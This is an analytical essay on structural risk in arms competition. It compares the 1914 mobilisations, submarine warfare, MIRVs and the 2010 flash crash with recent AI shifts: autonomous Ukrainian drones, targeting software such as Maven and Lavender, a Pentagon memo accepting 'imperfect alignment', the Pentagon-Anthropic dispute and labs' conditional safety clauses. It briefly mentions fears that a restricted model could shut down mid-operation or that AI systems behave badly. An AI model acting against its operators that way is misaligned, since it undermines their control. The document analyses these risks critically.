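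Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged when they used the railways as their example of structural risk. At one extreme, A. J. P. Taylor claimed that timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, repeats the claim but adds that stopping the trains, though difficult, was technically possible. *War Planning* describes the pre-war planners as anxious, poorly informed and prone to last-minute reversals, which suggests that their plans were not unstoppable.

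In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg thinks it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut off negotiations that might have succeeded. At three o'clock that morning the German chancellor had demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution, but only after news that Russia had begun to mobilise against Austria prompted him to do so. Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia because it expected Russia to grow too strong to fight later, which would mean that the order of the mobilisations does not explain the war.

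Van Evera argues that days seemed decisive because Europe's armies wrongly thought that attack had the advantage. Railways, machine guns and barbed wire all favoured the defender, in his view, so starting a few days late should have done little harm. In the terms of the two-state game, the armies had greatly overestimated g, the value of being the only fast side. This explanation fits the evidence best, because it accounts for both the real panic over timetables and the freedom that planners had kept. It also allows for the influence of individuals. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914, later wrote that the war could have been avoided at the time if different men had been in charge of the army.

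The National Interest's *The Great War* says Barbara Tuchman's account of inflexible timetables in *The Guns of August* was mistaken but had considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy had read the book and did not want to stumble into war the same way.

### Jan Bloch and the deadlocked war

The faith in attack persisted despite a detailed forecast that attacks would fail. The forecast came from Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune building railways for the Russian empire, including strategic lines for its army. He published a six-volume study of future war at the end of the 1890s. According to Herrmann, he spent years reading the technical literature, questioned officers from several countries and ran his own tests on a shooting range.

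Bloch reasoned that smokeless powder and magazine rifles would make the last few hundred yards before an enemy position almost impossible to cross. Soldiers would have to dig in, and he wrote that "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle." With armies of millions, the trenches would cover whole frontiers and leave no flank to go around. Neither side could win a decisive battle, and the war would continue until food ran out and exhausted peoples turned on their governments. Most of this happened between 1914 and 1918.

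Bloch's arithmetic was less reliable than his reasoning. Armies in the war of 1870 had lost about 9 per cent of their strength, and he estimated that the new weapons were 40 times as effective. Multiplying the two gives losses of 360 per cent. He acknowledged that this figure was absurd, but took it to mean that armies could now destroy forces several times larger than any they could field. He also wrongly concluded that governments would not fight such a war. A reviewer in The Spectator noted in 1899 that by "impossible" Bloch meant that great wars would be impossible if rulers and peoples took his arguments to heart.

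In June 1901 Bloch presented his case to British officers at a military institute in London, and History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* records their replies. A cavalry colonel complained that Bloch had "simply wiped the floor with us", and a retired general attacked his "namby-pamby so-called humanitarianism". Others made better points. Admiral Fremantle observed that huge casualties had never stopped wars before, which was a better guide to the future than Bloch's own forecast. Artillerymen could fairly say that he had overlooked heavy guns firing from out of sight.

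The army recognised the power of the defence, but decided that attackers needed more artillery and more determined men. Japanese frontal attacks then succeeded in the war with Russia of 1904 and 1905, which seemed to support this view. A British artillery captain wrote in 1906 that the offensive had always succeeded in that war. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart later used the same war to show that Bloch had been right.

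Some of the reasoning on the other side was poor even by the standards of the time. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to show mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. The calculation, which Van Evera quotes, leaves out that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders lie in a trench.

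Bloch's warning had some effect outside the armies. Interest among educated readers helped bring about the Hague peace conference of 1899, according to 1914-1918-online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014). The conference created a court of arbitration but did not limit armaments. France also had an option that required no agreement. Auguste Grouard, a French colonel, advised it to let the enemy move first and then counterattack. If Bloch was right about defensive firepower, following this advice would not have made France weaker. Instead, France attacked in August 1914 and suffered very heavy losses.

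### Submarines against merchant ships

Before 1914 a warship that met an enemy merchant vessel had to stop and search it. The warship could seize the cargo but could not simply sink the vessel. Submarines could hardly follow these rules. They had no spare sailors to take a captured ship into port and no room for its crew, and on the surface they were slow and fragile. A navy that relied on submarines to cut off trade would therefore have a strong reason to fire without warning.

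Arthur Conan Doyle published a story in July 1914 in which a small country with eight submarines ignores the rules, sinks the ships that carry Britain's food and forces Britain to make peace within weeks. The magazine asked naval experts to comment, and the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* quotes several of them. One naval historian thought Conan Doyle had found the empire's weakest point, but Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not think that "any civilized nation will torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships."

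Lord Fisher, a former head of the Royal Navy, also warned the government, in a memorandum written early in 1914, that submarines would be used to sink merchant ships. Four years later a minister told parliament that Fisher had given the memorandum personally to the prime minister and to Winston Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty (Hansard, 1918). It had not gone to the navy's governing board or the Committee of Imperial Defence. But Churchill had written to three of the board's members about a Fisher paper on submarines on 25 December 1913, according to a catalogue entry at the Churchill Archives Centre (1913). The entry does not make clear whether that paper was an earlier version of the memorandum. Churchill rejected Fisher's main point, telling him in January 1914 that he did not believe a civilised power would ever use submarines to sink merchant vessels.

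Opinion had barely changed a year later. When the German admiral Tirpitz suggested such a campaign in an interview, The Spectator wrote in January 1915 that it would be "unmitigated murder". Germany announced the campaign within weeks. In May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania and killed almost 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Germany soon restricted its attacks, then lifted the restrictions in February 1917 and sank 1,845,000 tons of shipping in three months. By some estimates, Britain had only a few weeks' worth of food left. Convoys saved Britain, and the campaign helped to bring the United States into the war.

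Germany chose the campaign deliberately, so the campaign itself was not emergent. The lasting change was in the incentives other navies later faced. By the end of 1936 the main naval powers, including Germany, had agreed that submarines must follow the old rules. But on 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, even though the United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because of this practice.

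A public warning can also have side effects. German newspapers credited Conan Doyle with the idea for the blockade, and the propaganda hurt him, though his biographer thinks it unlikely that the German navy needed his help. A forecaster with better access to naval secrets might have done real damage.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The Pentagon had good reason to want them, since the Soviet Union was building missile defences and the cheapest way to overwhelm these was to send more warheads than they could stop.

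Critics in Washington also saw that putting several warheads on each missile would give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys about 80 of its rival's missiles and has none left, while the rival still has 20. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo by firing only 67 missiles. It then destroys about 96 of its rival's missiles, assuming the warheads fail independently of each other. The attacker still has 33 missiles with 99 warheads, while the rival has about 4 missiles with 12. This incentive to fire first arises even though neither state has built more missiles or become more hostile.

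Scientists and members of Congress made this argument in public before the first deployment. In 1969 Senator Edward Brooke led a campaign to stop the flight tests, because a ban would be much harder to check once the tests had succeeded. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. The Nixon administration deployed the first MIRVed missiles that June.

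American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban that spring, but each side made an offer that suited its position. The United States proposed to forbid testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRVs, proposed to forbid production and deployment but not testing. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences then removed much of the original reason for MIRVs without restricting them. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, and within a few years American officials worried that large Soviet missiles with many warheads could destroy American missile silos. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the debate, said he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

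This is the clearest warning of the group, since the critics named the mechanism, the likely Soviet response and the date after which a remedy would become harder. They were right about the incentives, but neither country launched a first strike, partly because both kept missiles on submarines that silo-killing warheads could not reach. The competition still brought decades of expense and anxiety. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but that treaty never came into force.

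### The knockout blow from the air

Between the world wars many informed people expected bombers to destroy great cities within days and force governments to surrender. The Italian general Giulio Douhet developed the theory in 1921. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told parliament that "the bomber will always get through". The following year H. G. Wells published a novel in which he predicted a war between Germany and Poland, with mass bombing of cities, that would start in January 1940, four months later than the actual war did.

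The experts were far less accurate about the consequences. British planners used the casualties from a few German raids on London in the First World War to calculate a rate of about 50 per ton of bombs, then multiplied it by the tonnage they expected. By 1937 officials were preparing for 600,000 deaths in the first sixty days. German air and missile attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. Psychiatrists had also predicted millions of mental breakdowns, which did not happen.

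The forecasts about bombing were wrong partly because people acted on them. Fear of bombers was one reason Britain funded radar, which its scientists began developing in 1935 and which by 1940 allowed fighters to meet the attackers. But defence does not explain why German society kept working under much heavier bombing than Britain suffered. Douhet and his followers had underestimated how much people could endure. Their mistake affected policy, because dread of air attack made British ministers more reluctant to risk war over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

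Bloch and air theorists such as Douhet reasoned in much the same way. They measured how deadly a new weapon was, applied the result to a war between industrial countries, and concluded that society would collapse. Bloch was mostly right and Douhet mostly wrong, but a minister reading both in advance would have struggled to tell which was right, especially since the air theorists had more support from the professionals.

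### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are a much better documented comparison, because exchanges record the time of every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a reconstruction. It centres on the E-Mini, a contract whose price tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

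| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume and ignores price and time. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms, which had bought some of these contracts, start to sell them. The price falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The high-speed firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and end up with only about 200 more than before. |
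| 2:45:28 | The exchange's own software stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Many automated traders withdraw from individual shares. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier. |

The loop in the middle rows matters most. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, on the assumption that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more. But much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Each program worked roughly as its owner had specified, and together they drove some shares down to a penny.

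Investigators have disputed this account. The exchange's owner objected to the emphasis on the fund's sales. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Experts have argued for years over half an hour of trades despite excellent, time-stamped data, so the dispute over July 1914 is unlikely to end.

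The SEC had some idea of the danger beforehand. In January 2010 it asked the public whether fast traders with similar strategies might all lose money together and cause large swings in prices. Regulators had also introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but these did not take effect on 6 May because they required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10 per cent and it fell by a little over 9.

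Regulators responded quickly, and by June 2010 they had introduced five-minute pauses for any share in the S&P 500 that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. A year later they extended the pauses to nearly all listed shares. In 2013 they began replacing these with price limits that move with the market, and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 per cent fall. That halt stopped trading four times in March 2020. Trading firms could not opt out of these rules, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points to this as an advantage that regulating firms has over restraining rival states. Halts also require little from traders. Buyers returned to the E-Mini after a pause of only five seconds, and no trader had to give up its fast machines or trust competitors to give up theirs.

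### Failures to foresee and failures to act

The deployment of multiple warheads was a failure to act on a known risk. The critics reached the people in charge, who understood the argument well enough to negotiate about it but went ahead for reasons that seemed better at the time. The railway case was also a failure to act, because generals knew that one mobilisation would set off another, though they misjudged how much a few days were worth. The flash crash was a milder failure to act, since the regulators had a suitable tool but had set it for a different sort of crash.

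The submarine comes closest to a failure to foresee. Churchill had the forecast but could not believe it, because he judged what an enemy would do in a desperate war by what decent people thought in peacetime. Bloch's case is harder to classify, because his readers failed to recognise a correct forecast but had some good reasons to doubt it, including a recent war that appeared to refute him.

In every case somebody described at least part of the danger in advance, so such changes are not always invisible until they happen. But these cases are very weak evidence about how often foresight works, because historians look for warnings after a disaster and usually find one, while the many warnings that came to nothing go unread. Suppose experts issue 100 specific warnings in a decade and 5 come true. Someone who studies only the 5 disasters will find an ignored warning each time and conclude that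 governments should listen, but a government that acted on all 100 would be wrong 95 times.

The sample is skewed in other ways. The knockout blow was chosen because it was a false alarm, so the sample can't show how often such warnings are right. It also leaves out changes that nobody predicted and dangers that somebody averted, which attract less attention because they lack a famous forecaster or a disaster. Four of the five military cases come from Europe's great powers between 1890 and 1945. The cases can still suggest what to check in a new warning, such as whether the forecaster identifies a mechanism and whether a remedy will become harder after a certain date. The MIRV critics' warning met both conditions, while Bloch's warning and the prediction that bombers would end civilisation met only the first.

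## What has AI already shifted in arms competition, and did anyone choose it?

The evidence on how AI has changed arms competition since 2025 comes mainly from news reports, court filings and interested parties, so its numbers are rougher than those for the flash crash, but it shows three shifts in some detail. Drones in Ukraine increasingly finish their attacks without an operator. Software has multiplied the number of targets that American and Israeli forces can find and strike. Companies that sell AI models now face consequences for refusing military uses, or for keeping safeguards that their rivals drop. Ministers or generals ordered some of these changes, and the one-actor test helps to separate those from the changes that nobody ordered.

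### Drones that finish the attack alone

The most common attack drone at the front in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Both armies use jammers to disrupt the radio link between pilot and drone with noise. A jammer often stands beside the vehicle or trench it protects, and a diving drone drops behind trees and buildings that weaken its signal, so pilots tend to lose control just before impact. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by the name Mex described a strike from 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and said his team could not have hit it without the AI guidance.

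With the guidance he meant, the pilot picks a target on the screen and a small computer on the drone steers towards it until impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the software only has to follow one object for about that long. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by the Russians, in which a drone locks on and keeps going after its signal has failed. According to the military news site Trench Art, small drones got this kind of targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

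Longer flights brought a second problem, because jammers also block or falsify satellite navigation. Engineers responded by having drones use cameras to match the roads and rivers below to stored satellite images. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones navigate this way, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, when software searches the live video for military equipment (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

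Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) reports that, according to President Zelensky, Ukrainian strikes beyond 20 kilometres quadrupled between February and April. Many of the later strikes used the Hornet, an American-designed drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, or about 110 a day, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

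Breaking Defense (2025) quoted a think-tank estimate that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the top of both ranges, a commander with a fixed supply of drones could hit four times as many targets, which is a strong reason to want the software even if it sometimes picks the wrong vehicle.

In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a frontline drone pilot named Bohdan called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggles with vehicles moving over rough ground. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI usually handles single functions, such as the last stretch of navigation, rather than finding, selecting and attacking a target from start to finish. The Hornet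 may have moved beyond that, since Janes describes it as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. But Modern Ghana cautions that its exact use of AI is very hard to establish.

Nearly every step in this sequence was deliberate. Officers ordered the jammers, engineers designed the guidance, and Ukraine's government wanted more autonomy anyway to keep its soldiers out of danger. A new incentive emerged from these choices. Each improvement in jamming made the link to a human pilot a greater liability, so the more one side invested in jamming, the more reason its enemy had to do without pilots.

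If one Ukrainian battalion had refused the new guidance, it would have lost more drones and the rest of the army would have kept using it. Even if all of Ukraine had refused, Russia would still have had a reason to automate, because Ukraine jams drones too. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, used on-board AI to search for and choose targets. By the one-actor test, the change is structural as long as the war continues. But Russia's government started the war and could end it, which would immediately remove most of the pressure to automate.

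Some drones avoid jamming another way, by trailing a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect. The pilot stays in control all the way to the target. Russia adopted these drones early, and Bohdan expected them to spread. But the cable limits a drone's range, so it cannot be used for a strike 200 kilometres away. Competition pushed most strongly towards machine control at long range, where cable was least practical.

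The incentive already affects armed forces that have never faced Russian jammers. Janes shows US Marines launching a Hornet at an exercise in California in July 2026. Any force that plans to fight a capable enemy now has to work out how its drones would operate without a signal.

### Software that proposes targets

A drone's guidance takes over after somebody has decided to attack, while decision-support systems are used earlier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on military autonomy at the Pentagon, distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets during it, and using a weapon against a target. Decision-support systems are used in the second stage, and the weapons that operators then use may or may not be autonomous.

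The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a shared map, marks possible targets and passes them from one officer to the next. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven matched the targeting work of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

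US Central Command used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Steckler (2026), a former army aviation officer, found that such software had significantly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but had neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights. His study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, was written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The military insisted that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

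The Israeli figures are more detailed and more disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israeli intelligence used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. In an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

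The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to independently examine each target before a strike. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the accusations come from anonymous officers and the denial comes from the military itself.

At 20 seconds per target, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. An army that wants to use the whole list must find many more analysts or cut the time spent on each name.

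Hamas had no comparable software, so Israel was not under pressure to match a faster system. If the officers' account is right, Israeli commanders decided how little checking was enough, and other commanders could have decided differently. The cut in approval time was therefore mainly a decision, and particular people are answerable for it. It belongs in an account of structural change only because every army that buys software like Lavender faces the same temptation. Careful checking caused no delay when finding targets was slow, but once software finds targets faster than people can check them, checking holds up the process, and any officer under pressure for results has a reason to shorten it.

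The American case is more mixed, because American planners want speed with a rival like China in mind but used it against Iran, a far weaker opponent. Steckler's finding also suggests that speed may help less than its advocates expect, because striking more targets in a day did not win the war. In the two-state game, that would be a reason to lower the estimate of g, the value of being the only side with fast machines.

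### The order to go faster

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, put speed at the centre of policy in a six-page memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, using the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. As the Department of War (2026) text shows, Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". The orders that follow are unusually specific:

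- The newest commercial AI models must reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to manage this becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not set by law. Hegseth's list of possible obstacles includes testing and certification.
- Officials must report every month on how quickly the main projects deploy and operate.
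- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.
- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Agent Network, one of the seven showcase projects leading the effort, is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Hegseth also addressed the danger directly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what its makers and users intend. A later inquiry therefore can't conclude that the department overlooked the possibility of badly behaved systems. In legal terms, his statement rules out accident and negligence. It leaves open whether the choice was reckless, because Hegseth justifies the risk by pointing to the race with rivals.

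The memorandum is a signed order, so it can hardly count as emergent in itself. But the general direction would probably have been the same under another secretary, since the Pentagon was already using Maven and buying commercial models before Hegseth took office. The willingness to waive tests and the insistence on "any lawful use" are more clearly his own choices.

The monthly reports may have effects that Hegseth did not plan. If an office that deploys a tool in three weeks ranks above one that takes ten, the slower office will look for steps to cut, and another round of testing is an obvious one to cut, even if nobody orders it to test less. A deliberate order from the top can therefore start a competition among offices that nobody planned, in which each office watches the others more closely than it watches China.

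### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those terms were in force, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing partly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing.

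| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces a ban for military contractors. |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives commanders 180 days to remove the products. |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory tells its contractors to remove them by 1 September. |
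| Mid-August | Contractors learn that they need not remove them immediately after all. |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco finds that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel ban under a different law, by two votes to one. |
| 20 October | Seventeen former senior officials ask that court to hear the case again. |

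The summer order and its reversal show how confused the policy had become. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), based on leaked memos, first reported the July order. Its deadline of 1 September fell four weeks before the department-wide one on the 29th. Contractors had to look for Anthropic's software everywhere in their systems, including in products they had bought from other firms. General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) shows that the ban had already reached contractors' suppliers in April, when the drone maker told its own to comply.

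The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which called Washington's approach to AI "shambolic", reported in August that many of the largest contractors had received such a letter. About a month after the letter, the same contractors heard that they could keep the products for now, depending on the lawsuits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting.

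The courts disagreed about the reasons for the ban. The San Francisco judge found that Anthropic had no hidden access to its models once the military had installed them, and that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the majority in Washington thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. Either way, the government imposed the ban deliberately. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's terms for well over a year, so competition with China did not force it to change them that winter.

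The consequences for other suppliers are harder to attribute to one man. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The next day, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened his own talks with the department. Altman urged the department not to blacklist Anthropic and said OpenAI also objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that Altman claimed the deal contained the same two limits and a third, while officials said it allowed use for "all lawful purposes".

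Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified systems had switched to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he was not a neutral judge. Questions about structural change rarely get such a direct test. One supplier held back and suffered heavily for it, and the customer obtained similar software from that supplier's competitors within about seven months.

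The dispute also made any later refusal less effective. Michael thought that, whatever one made of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model that might fall behind. That is a sound reason to use several suppliers, but it also means the Pentagon can turn to another supplier when one refuses. If each supplier has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing some use, the chance that the Pentagon has to go without falls from 50 per cent with one supplier to about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) with four.

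Real refusals would not be independent. More than 300 Google employees and 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to take the same position as Anthropic, and a joint refusal by the main suppliers would have been much harder to get around. But the penalty gives each supplier a reason not to join one. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The former officials who asked for a rehearing warn in their brief that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" if it stands, Vincent reported in October.

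A supplier without close competitors is in a stronger position. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, has continued to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding weaknesses in software. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June allowed for this and also ordered a sweeping revision of the previous administration's safeguards on military AI. A recently departed official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". The government was able to punish Anthropic where it had substitutes, but it made an exception for Mythos because it feared falling behind.

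### Safeguards that depend on rivals

AI companies also watch each other's precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the protections a dangerous model needs before release. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

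Anthropic had a similar escape clause in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024. It went further in February 2026, in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic gave up this broader limit on itself while it was risking billions of dollars over two limits on military use.

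There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a careless company already offers a dangerous capability, a careful one protects few people by withholding it and may lose the customers and researchers that give it influence. The problem arises when several companies reason this way. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 90, 90 and 50 out of 100. The first lowers its score to 60, which is still stricter than the laxest, and the second does the same. If a newcomer then enters at 30, both have grounds to drop to 40. At every step, each can truthfully say that it is safer than the worst company and adds little to the total risk, but the worst company has in effect set the standard for the others.

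A promise that depends on what others do can also support cooperation. In the trust dilemma, "I will hold back if you do" is a sensible policy. OpenAI's clause contains only half of that policy, because it allows looser safeguards when a rival is lax but does not promise stricter ones when a rival is careful. A firm that refused to relax its safeguards would reduce its own share of the danger but not the rest, so the one-actor test suggests that the danger is structural. But under the same test, whichever company lowers its safeguards first also deserves attention, because the clauses have no effect until one does.

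These clauses mostly concern dangers such as help with biological attacks, and none was written for weapons. They matter to arms competition because the same few companies supply the armed forces, which now want each new model within 30 days of its release. If a company relaxes a safeguard on a new model for commercial reasons, that model could therefore reach military users within a month.

### How slow is adoption?

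All three shifts look less dramatic when compared with what armed forces actually use. Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as his test case. He concludes that the technology is still far from transforming the American military. Most of its AI systems are narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and American drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots. Decades of superiority have left the armed forces with settled habits and slow procedures, and the defense industry has shrunk. Mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacing Chinese components for which no substitutes yet exist, and using the drones well would require rewriting doctrine and retraining units.

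People inside the Pentagon describe similar frustrations. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government computers. At work, he could not build agents or connect the department's AI platform to his email. Another official had ordered his team to put all work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. The order suggests that not all staff feel competitive pressure to use AI.

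The removal of Anthropic's software unintentionally tested how quickly the Pentagon could replace AI tools. Hegseth's original six-month deadline was 27 August. The memo of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical one of 2 April moved it to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. In March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic tools then in use against Iran. Still, moving 90 per cent of classified work in about half a year is fast compared with the 25 years the department took to field a fighter.

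Horowitz and Kahn add that much of what looks new is old, since automated defences such as the Patriot missile system and the guns that protect American warships date from the 1980s. They also doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, would yet add anything useful to an autonomous weapon, and note that such a model would need far more testing. If they are right, the use of these models in autonomous weapons, one of the two uses the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over, was still largely hypothetical.

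This is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition is sweeping armed forces along. It applies less to Ukraine, which put AI guidance on thousands of drones in about two years while fighting for its survival, and to targeting software, which needs no new factories. Steckler expects the pace to depend on the stakes. He argues that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers, but by then it might be too late to build the drones or retrain the units that would use them. He therefore advises starting now, but modernising testing and oversight rather than removing them, because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust. Hegseth's memorandum, by contrast, lists testing among the obstacles.

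## Why are these shifts hard to foresee?

Hegseth accepted in writing the risk that AI would behave badly, so ignorance cannot explain all the consequences of his memorandum. People fail to foresee the consequences of their actions for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, more intelligence reports would help a minister who does not know how a rival will react, but not one who doesn't read them.

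### Merton's five causes

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic list of five reasons why actions have unforeseen consequences in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). The table applies them to a defence ministry considering automating its missile defences.

| Cause | In the ministry | Would more information help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Officials do not know how the rival will respond | Yes, if anyone can find out |
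| Error | They assume the new software will behave like the old, because the old worked | Only if they also doubt their own experience |
| Immediate interest | They need the system this year and do not ask what the rival will build next year | Very little |
| Basic values | They believe no soldier should hold a post that a machine could hold, whatever follows | Very little |
| Self-defeating prediction | A public warning leads to precautions, and the predicted crisis never comes | The information itself changes the outcome |

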